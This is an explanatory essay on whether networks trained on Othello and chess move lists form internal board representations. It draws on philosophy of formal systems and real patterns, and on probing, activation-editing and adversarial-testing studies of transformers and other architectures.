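A photograph, a score sheet and a computer log can all record the same placement, though they are physically very different. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains this by treating games like chess as formal systems, each defined by its tokens, its starting position and the moves allowed in each position. Anything that doesn't affect the moves, such as the weather or the price of the pieces, is outside the game. Each pawn in an ornate set may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the same moves are open to them.

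Haugeland calls such systems digital because they are self-contained, every relevant feature is perfectly definite, and a player can check whether a move is legal in a finite number of steps. Definiteness also keeps small errors from accumulating. If a player puts a knight down a centimetre from the middle of f3, the knight is still on f3, and the offset doesn't affect its next move. FIDE lets players straighten their pieces between moves if they announce it first.

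Haugeland's most striking example uses a solitaire game with 32 pegs on a cross-shaped board of 33 holes. The player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg in between. A second game has 33 labelled dominoes and two baskets, and the player moves certain groups of three dominoes, each to the opposite basket. Each domino represents a hole, and its basket shows whether the hole is full. Every position and move in one game has a counterpart in the other, although few people would guess this from watching them. Since the positions of the two games are recodings of each other, a learner could have all the information in a position without representing anything like a board.

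Tournament chess fits this account less neatly. A player who deliberately touches the king must move it if it has a legal move, so watching the player's hand can help predict the next move. Castling with both hands and then pressing the clock counts as an illegal move. FIDE also lists about 39 places where the arbiter has to use judgement, and gives a rook partway between d1 and e1 as an example of a displaced piece. Haugeland could reply that all this belongs to the tournament and not to chess. That is reasonable, but someone then has to decide what to leave out before the game becomes self-contained, and arbiters also help keep positions definite.

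### A chess position with no board

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a more extreme change of material, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on turns or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all remaining cells turn or stay off. Patterns in this grid can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer. If each cell were a millimetre across, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

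A spectator could predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell at each tick, but a single chess move takes a few hundred thousand ticks. A spectator who knew how the machine encoded its pieces could instead work out White's best move and predict the cells that represent it. This would take vastly less work, though the prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might damage the machine.

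Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone can find it. The chess positions in the grid pass this test, and so does the placement in the tournament hall. If the placement takes 40 bits to describe, describing it once for all five records (two sheets, two photographs and the log) instead of separately for each saves about 160 bits.

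However, a pattern can be real in this sense without many learners finding it. Dennett expects the huge grid to mean almost nothing to people who don't suspect that it could contain a computer. He also allows that two people can find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern with many exceptions, and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both may win money betting on what comes next, and Dennett thinks there may be no basis for calling either wrong. Even on an ordinary chessboard, what people notice depends on what they know. In Adriaan de Groot's research, which Dennett cites, expert players could recall a position from a real game almost at once but did much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices found both equally hard.

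The standard for natural latents is stricter, because two natural latents over the same observations must determine each other. Applying that result to the grid would first require deciding which parts of the grid count as separate observations, since the pixels aren't already divided into photographs and score sheets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, as Dennett describes his view, is stricter in another way, holding that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also shows up as structures in their brains. The equivalent for a chess program would be a position stored inside it, which researchers have looked for in networks that predict chess moves.

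### Which parts are conventional

The rules of chess are conventional in Lewis's sense that they could have been different, and people can still change them. FIDE (2026) reported in August that its Council had sent a draft of the Laws to a working group. If a future version abolished *en passant*, the legal position would contain slightly less information, but a photograph of the board would show the same placement. FIDE also publishes guidelines for Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game. A reader can work out the placement from a Chess960 score sheet only if they also know the starting arrangement.

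Once people follow a particular set of rules, the position is a fact about their game that outsiders can get right or wrong. FIDE's rules also treat the position as distinct from whatever arrangement of pieces is now on the board. A player who knocks over pieces has to restore the correct position. If the players discover that the board has been the wrong way round, they transfer the position to a correctly placed board and carry on. After an illegal move in a standard game, they go back to the position before it, or to the last one they can identify.

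The position also depends on what people do, including whether they enforce the rules. In rapid chess with limited supervision, an illegal move normally stands once the opponent has replied. To keep track of the game after that, an observer has to watch the board rather than assume that every move was legal.

The official result depends more on convention. Both players sign the score sheets to confirm it, and under the Laws the signed result stands even if it is incorrect, unless the arbiter decides otherwise. If they sign for a draw after White has given checkmate, and the arbiter lets it stand, the game is officially a draw even though the moves on both score sheets end in checkmate.

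## The Othello board in networks that predict moves

A chess score sheet is useful because its readers already know how the pieces move. Researchers have studied what a learner does with lists of moves without being told the rules or shown a board, mostly using Othello, which is simpler than chess.

Othello has an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle, two black and two white. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses the turn. When neither player can move, usually because the board is full, whoever has more discs wins. Discs never leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

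Suppose letters name the rows and numbers name the columns, and the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. The record of the game so far is just "C5". It doesn't include the colours of the discs or the change at D5.

### Recovering a board from lists of moves

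In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had one symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and nothing in its input indicated that C5 and D5 are neighbours. One version learned from about 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing.

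On games outside the training data, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorisation can't explain the 0.01% rate, because Li and colleagues also trained a new network without the games that opened at C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

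They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20% at every layer, compared with about 27% or more for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, had an error rate of only 1.7% at their best, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. Their lowest error rate for the championship network was 9.4%.

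To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited its activations $x$. They chose an altered board $B'$, measured the error $\mathcal{L}$ between it and the probe's reading $p(x)$, and repeatedly moved the activations in the direction that reduced the error:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of each step. Later layers also draw on the earlier moves and could undo an edit to a single layer, so Li and colleagues edited every layer from a chosen one onwards.

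In the opening above, turning D5 back to white would make C6 illegal for White and B5, D3 and F5 legal. If the network uses its internal board, editing that board in the same way should change its predictions to match. In 1,000 tests, the predictions before the edit differed from the legal moves on the altered board by about 2.7 squares on average, and the predictions after it by about 0.12. The edits worked even when no legal game could have produced the altered board.

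The poor results on untrained networks suggest that the probe didn't compute the whole board itself, but it may have computed part of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this caution. A linear probe would leave much less doubt.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing the probe's labels. They trained a linear probe to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with about 75% for a linear probe with the original labels on the same network.

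A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black when

$$m \times t = +1.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can compute this product, for the same reason that no linear classifier can tell whether two on-off values match. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, which is why Li and colleagues found the board with that kind of probe.

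The new labels also made edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, which left about 0.10 errors per position. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per position. Some parts of the network attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves, so the network seems to build the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" from the start.

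Once you know whose turn it is, you can work out the black-and-white board from the mine-and-yours board and vice versa, so each is a recoding of the other. A natural latent is fixed only up to recoding, so the hypothesis doesn't favour the human labels, black and white. The training data also explain why the network might lack these labels, since swapping the players' colours for a whole game would leave the list of moves unchanged. The data distinguish black from white only by who moved first, and the rules of Othello treat both players alike.

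People can also describe the board either way. The colours are painted on the discs, but a player looking for a move has to think about which discs are their own. The network's representation therefore matches one of the ways people describe the board, and the earlier linear probes failed because of the labels the researchers chose. If Nanda and colleagues hadn't tried other labels, those failures would still look like evidence that the network had no simple representation of the board.

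### Do other networks find the same board?

Finding a board representation in one network is little evidence that different networks converge on it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. On championship games, models without earlier language training had error rates of 3.6% to 5.7%. When they had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates rose to 2.8% to 5.5% on random games and 21.9% to 28.1% on championship games.

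Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. When they fitted it on matching positions from random games, the similarity after mapping ranged from 74% for LLaMA-2 and Mistral to 93% for GPT-2 and Bart. They consider their results considerably stronger evidence that language models learn the Othello board than the earlier probes provided.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence than that. Its models had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games such models predicted illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so the models didn't share an accurate representation of which moves are legal. The activations also came from the final layer, where they could be similar because the models were about to predict similar moves. All seven models are transformers, so the study doesn't test whether networks with very different architectures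 represent the board in the same way.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, made a more controlled comparison inside single networks. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version that named the squares in a scrambled code. The directions that linear probes found for the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03, as expected by chance. Fitting a rotation of the activation space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. Rotating the activations partway through the network also made it predict the right moves in the scrambled code. The network's representations of the two boards were therefore nearly the same apart from a rotation, and the names of the squares hardly mattered. However, training encourages a single network to reuse the same computations, so this isn't the same as two networks converging independently.

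Chawla and colleagues also tested variants of Othello, including one where a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board. A network trained on both this game and standard Othello used largely the same directions to represent both boards, and edits made with one game's probe worked nearly as well in the other. The representations differed mainly on squares whose states were likely to differ between the two games.

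In another variant, trapped discs leave the board. Games under these rules soon contain moves that are illegal in ordinary Othello. Chawla and colleagues expected at most about one in 20 million random games of the variant to still be legal in ordinary Othello after move 12. When they gave the network longer move sequences that were legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Both boards follow from the same moves, but the network accurately represented only the one likely to matter for predicting the next move.

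### How the network works out the board

An accurate internal board could come from a general procedure for flipping discs or from many narrow rules. In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued for narrow rules. For example, they found a neuron that becomes active when a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the player who just moved is now the opponent. The rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct its errors.

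In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Layer 5 is one of the two layers that contribute most to computing legal moves from the board.

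They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern making a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the middle 4-by-4 area, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons clearly contribute to the patterns their trees describe, but most predictions survived without them, so the network must have other ways to find the same moves.

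Other work suggests that the stored board is more orderly than the rules that produce it. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these come from a smaller set of parts. Their probe learns a vector $\mathbf{r}_s$ for each square and a vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ for each label, turns the activations into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, and scores each combination as

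$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\, \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c.$$

This probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. One of the two label dimensions separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". Edits based on this probe also changed the predicted moves as expected.

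The square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, although the network never saw one. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its neighbours on the real board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. For a probe fitted to artificial random codes of the same boards, distance explains 24%, so the statistics of the game produce only part of the effect. Lee and colleagues show that the network's board can be described compactly in terms of separate squares and labels, but they don't claim that the network stores it that way.

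### What the networks carry over to a new task

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves. A natural abstraction should also be useful for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, is named after a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. It examines a network's behaviour after further training, without access to its activations.

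The experimenters give every board a random label of 0 or 1, so lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same label. They train the network a little further on 100 labelled lists and record its predictions for other lists. They do this 100 times in all, each time starting from the original network with new random labels. If the network generalises from the board, it should always give the same prediction for two lists that lead to the same board, and its predictions for different boards should be unrelated.

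Let $\phi(x)$ be the board that results from a list $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the network's answer after training on the labelled set $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same output for the same board, and D-IB is high if it gives different outputs for different boards. A network that always output 0 would score perfectly on R-IB and nothing on D-IB, so both are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

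They tested five architectures. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time and carry a memory forward. Mamba and Mamba-2 do something similar with a different kind of memory, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier moves at every step. After training on Othello moves, each network's top prediction was legal at least 99.2% of the time. The table compares each network with an untrained copy. The last column gives accuracy on a separate task, learning whether Black or White has more discs.

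| Architecture | R-IB, untrained → trained | D-IB, untrained → trained | Who has more discs, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks more consistent when the board was the same, but all five became worse at distinguishing different boards. The transformer's R-IB hardly changed, and its D-IB fell by more than a fifth. This is the most surprising of the five results, because the best evidence for an internal board comes from transformers.

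One possible reason for the poor D-IB scores is that the test penalises networks for giving similar answers for similar boards. It assigns labels at random, so it treats two boards that differ by one disc as completely unrelated, whereas a network that stores the board square by square would naturally give similar answers for both. Similar boards are common in the test because it uses only the first ten moves of 210 openings, all of which contain the same moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose these openings so that a network couldn't do well merely by checking whether two lists contained the same moves.

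This explanation doesn't account for the R-IB scores, because a network that relied only on the board would give the same answer for the same board, however it stored the squares. When the number of labelled lists given to the transformer rose from 10 to 500, its D-IB improved from 0.36 to 0.85, but its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. It was apparently learning about particular lists of moves as well as about boards.

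Training on moves improved every network's performance on the disc-majority task, which depends on the current score. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96%. Its accuracy also rose from 86% to 97% on whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 97% to nearly 100% on a similar question about the edges. The networks had therefore learned something from which the score is easy to compute. The linear probes suggest that this may be a direction that separates mine from yours on each square, since adding up the 64 readings should give a rough disc count. But these networks received the right answers during further training, so the result doesn't show that they had kept a count before.

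Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on these tasks, but their published numbers don't support this. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and give the size but not the sign of its correlation with accuracy, which is 0.48 for the disc majority, 0.65 for the two halves and 0.96 for the edges. Recalculating from the scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes to within rounding, but all three correlations are negative. The untrained RNN strongly affects them because its ratio is about 23 and no other exceeds 5, but they stay negative without it. The probe may still measure something real about how the networks generalise, but these results give no reason to think that a higher ratio improves accuracy.

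### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks weren't generalising from the board, they may have been generalising from something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suggest that this was the set of legal next moves, which is what the original training rewarded. They illustrate the idea with a simpler experiment.

A marker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, but it can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. At positions 2, 3 and 4, all three moves are legal, so a summary that records only the legal next moves merges these positions.

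Two moves are enough to tell positions 2, 3 and 4 apart. The marker can go right twice but not left twice from position 2, left twice but not right twice from position 4, and either way twice from position 3. This is an instance of the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. In the smallest machine that accepts exactly the legal sequences, for any two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though it may have to be long. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to criticise tests based on the next move.

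That earlier paper gives an extreme example in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that always picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states. Making legal moves almost every time is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks the state.

All five architectures predicted legal moves perfectly on the five-position line. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe, every network was worse at distinguishing positions with the same legal moves than positions with different ones. The transformer's D-IB score was 0.63 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for positions with different ones. The same was true in Othello, where the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones.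 The gaps for the other four networks ranged from 0.09 to 0.28.

Similarity could again explain part of this. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, while the other pairs are 2.3 steps apart. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably tend to look alike too. Another experiment is harder to explain by similarity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, and found that when the networks got the board wrong, their mistakes often left the legal moves unchanged.

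Merging is a more serious problem for the score, and looking further ahead doesn't remove it. No moves are legal once an Othello board is full, so the smallest machine that predicts legal moves perfectly, however far ahead, has only one state for all full boards, whether Black has won by 40 discs to 24 or lost by the same margin. The score separates these boards because it depends on discs that no longer affect anything else.

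Othello-GPT never processes a full board, because it takes at most 59 moves as input and filling the board takes 60. The moves in its main training data are random, so they don't depend on who is ahead. The network may contain enough information to compute the score, as the disc-majority results suggest, but predicting these games doesn't require the score, let alone a preference for a higher one.

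### Why the theory doesn't promise a board

None of the Othello papers applies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to lists of moves, but doing so helps explain the mixed results. If a game of random legal moves is stopped partway, $X_1$ can stand for the moves so far and $X_2$ for the moves still to come.

The board, together with whose turn it is, mediates between the past and future moves. But it isn't redundant, because someone who knows the rules can work out the board from the past moves but not from the future ones.

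The failure is large. When two squares are still empty, the rest of the game is one of at most five sequences of moves, since the players may fill neither square, only one of them, or both in either order. These moves can therefore carry at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information about the board, while the colours of the other 62 discs could contain up to 62 bits.

Since the board isn't redundant, a learner can predict the game perfectly with a mediator that doesn't determine the board. For example, it can group all boards that allow the same future moves, which loses the score of a full board. A learner can also keep the whole list of past moves without ever working out the board.

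A transformer can keep the list of moves especially easily, because the whole list remains available at every step. It could work out the legal moves from that list each time without assembling a position. A recurrent network has to fit what it needs into its memory, so one might expect it to rely more on the state. As that would suggest, the transformer scored lowest of the trained networks on both measures on the five-position line. In Othello, though, it had the highest R-IB of the five trained networks, so the architecture isn't the whole explanation.

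The theoretical picture would change if each list of moves came with a photograph of the board after the last move. The list and the photograph would each determine where the discs were, as a score sheet and a photograph do in tournament chess. With moves alone, a network may still compute the board because doing so is an efficient step towards predicting the next move. The same board can be used to check all 60 squares, and many different lists lead to it. That is a good reason to expect networks to converge on computing the board, but it depends on the learner and the data.

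### Heuristics or a world model

People who disagree about Othello-GPT often use "world model" in different senses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a fairly modest definition, under which a network contains a world model if some simple function of its activations, such as a linear one, gives a simplified description of the world that produced the data. To exclude trivial cases, the paper calls the model learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. Good predictions alone aren't enough, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game.

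Othello-GPT's board meets this standard, with one qualification. Whether a square is occupied is already in the input as a linear function of the list of moves, because a square is occupied if someone has played there. Whose disc is on the square isn't a linear function of the list, so the network has to compute it.

Under this definition, an accurate board counts as a world model even if hundreds of narrow rules together produce it. So the neurons that Lin and Singh's teams found don't refute the claim that the network has a world model, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that it has general rules for Othello and derives every prediction from a single board.

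The end of the game is the clearest problem for that stronger view. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares become legal moves, so simpler checks may be enough. But edits to the network's board representation still worked in late positions, leaving only 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to use the board representation and some shortcuts at the same time.

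Linear probes can also read legality directly from Othello-GPT. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that such probes could separate legal from illegal moves. The probes could also distinguish moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player. These results fit a network that computes the board and then converts it into legal moves, but also one with separate routes to legality. Cao and colleagues didn't edit these directions, so their results don't show which ones the network uses.

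The choice of training games matters. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of 2024 work by Vafa's group, the network trained on championship games doesn't treat identical boards as the same state, and can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games has these problems to a lesser degree.

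Part of the reason may be that there were far fewer championship games, but the kind of game probably matters too. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments with 20,000 games of either type, models that had not first been trained on language made illegal predictions 5% to 18% of the time on championship games and 24% to 38% on random ones. Experts repeat openings and avoid bad moves, so a network can often predict a legal move from these patterns. In random games the rules are the only regularity, so inferring the board helps a network more.

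## Chess positions in networks that predict moves

Probes read the Othello board less accurately from a network trained on championship games than from one trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small. Chess players have put billions of games online, so Karvonen trained two small transformers on 16 million of them, about 120 times the number of championship Othello games. Later studies of chess reach different conclusions about whether such networks rely on the position that a probe can read from them.

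Karvonen's larger network had 16 layers and the smaller had 8. Each read a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating memorised games. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen reported that a similar network had learned castling, *en passant* and promotion.

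### Reading the board and the players' strength

For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose between 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either the player to move or the opponent. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network of the same size. This is an average of about one wrong square in every four positions, so the probes may have classified every square correctly in as few as 74% of positions.

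In human games, unlike random ones, strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates the players' skill. The usual measure of skill is the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. Karvonen trained a second probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Estimating the exact rating was harder. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network, although most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900.

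In random games, the position fully mediates between past and future moves. In human games it does not fully do so, because a player who has blundered several times is more likely to blunder again, even from a position that a grandmaster could also have reached. A predictor therefore needs both the position and some estimate of the players' strength. Strength is also partly redundant, since either half of a game gives a rough estimate of it, and hundreds of games by the same player would give a much better one. Over large batches of games, strength should come close to being a natural latent, like the bias of a coin, even though it isn't part of the rules of chess.

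### Editing both variables

To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they would be legal if the pawn were removed. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

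An edit that only discouraged the planned move could produce much of this gain. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece removed. A queen moving to c2 would be an example. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of moves were of this kind. The network therefore seems to have treated the square as empty when it moved other pieces, as Othello-GPT did after similar edits. However, the edit also blurred the network's record of the other pawns.

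*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) found much the same in a 12-layer transformer trained on a month of online games. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, judged by how much probability the network gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into many simple features, succeeded only 41% of the time. The network's activations were also consistent when different orders of moves led to the same position, as one would expect if it tracked the position and not only the list of moves.

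Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of player strength, using the difference between its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones. Subtracting this difference cut the larger network's score against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while over 98% of its moves remained legal. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3%.

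Adding strength helped far more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The strength probe classified 99.4% of games with such openings as played by weak players. The network was probably predicting that players who had started so badly would keep playing badly. A player trying to win would have no reason to play worse because the earlier moves were poor, so this is decent evidence that the network predicts games without aiming to win them.

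### Opponents that look for illegal replies

Edits like these test the network in fairly ordinary positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for positions where the network would predict an illegal move. They call a network sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One illegal prediction is enough to show that a chess network is not sound, but no practical number of tests could prove that it is.

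The researchers trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games. The other three were strong games from the Millionbase collection, games between Stockfish and other engines, and human games from the website Lichess. The simplest objective was to predict the next move in the record. The second was to give equal probability to every legal move, because records of good games don't distinguish illegal moves from legal blunders. The other two objectives each combined one of these with training a linear board probe on the network's last layer.

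The networks receive each move as a pair of squares, such as e2 and e4. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) had used this notation because it allows a simple test without a probe. If the experimenter supplies only the first square, the second square that the network predicts gives a clue to which piece it represents on the first.

Each network played Black against five opponents, starting from 1,000 openings of ten moves (counting each player's moves separately) taken from its own training data. The opponents made only legal moves. The strongest could see the network's probabilities and looked one move ahead. If $s$ is the list of moves so far, $W(s,a)$ is the set of legal replies to a move $a$, and $M$ is the probability that the network gives to a reply $r$, this opponent chose the legal move $a$ with the largest value of

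$$f(a) = \max_{r \notin W(s,a)} M(r \mid s, a).$$

It played whichever move led the network to assign the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The table shows results for a variant that instead sums the probabilities of all illegal replies. The networks in the table had no board probe during training.

| Training games | Next move: legal in ordinary games | Next move: games with a forced error | All legal moves: legal in ordinary games | All legal moves: games with a forced error |
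|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 100.0% | 95.39% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40% | 100.0% | 96.71% | 100.0% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

In ordinary games, the twelve networks trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. None was sound, and the strongest opponent forced most of them into an error in nearly every game. The main exceptions were the networks trained to predict the next move in Stockfish or Lichess games.

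The network's usual error rate, even added up over a whole game, is far too low to explain this. Against the original version of the strongest opponent, the next-move network trained on 10 million random games lasted 51.5 moves on average, about 26 of them its own. At its usual error rate, it would make a mistake in only about 4% of games of that length, but the opponent succeeded in 97.2% of games.

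Some of these mistakes are better evidence than others about whether the network represents the position correctly. Balogh and Jelasity also counted it as an error if the network predicted the end of a game that wasn't over, and these errors made up about half of the failures of the network just described. About 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually after a blunder, so a network trained on them may be correct to predict an early end. Illegal moves caused most of the failures overall. The most common kinds included moving a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was, and moves such as jumping over a piece or castling illegally. A network could make these mistakes because it represented the position incorrectly, or because it represented the position correctly but misapplied the rules.

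### Three tests of the board probe

If the network relied on the position that the probe reads, confusing the probe should be a good way to cause illegal moves. One of the five opponents tried this by choosing whichever legal move most increased the probe's error. This made the probe less accurate, but the next-move network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in only 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% against an opponent that moved at random.

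When the probe-confusing opponent did induce an illegal move, that move was usually also illegal on the board the probe decoded. For the next-move networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 14% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. If the probe's mistakes had caused the illegal moves, the figure should have been much higher.

Balogh and Jelasity then asked which small changes to the last layer's activations would most affect the probe, and which would most affect move prediction. They calculated the gradient of each one's error, $g_B$ for the board and $g_M$ for the move, and measured how far apart the two directions were:

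$$1 - \frac{g_B \cdot g_M}{\lVert g_B \rVert \, \lVert g_M \rVert}.$$

This measure is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so on average, a change that improves the probe's reading barely improves move prediction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Averages near 1 could result from opposite effects cancelling out. Also, when a network already gives most of its probability to legal moves, most of its remaining error is in predicting which legal move the player chose. Correcting its record of a distant square would rarely reduce that error, even if the network used its record of the board to work out which moves were legal.

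For the next-move network trained on 10 million random games, a probe added after training read 95.5% of squares correctly, or 88.1% excluding squares correctly read as empty. When the probe was part of the training, both figures rose to almost exactly 100%. But the share of legal moves in ordinary games stayed the same to within 0.01 percentage points, and the strongest opponent did slightly better against the network. A network can evidently represent the board almost perfectly in its last layer without making legal moves more often. Toshniwal and colleagues had found that access to the board during training helped when there were few training games, but in this study training with the probe didn't help even the networks trained on 500,000 games.

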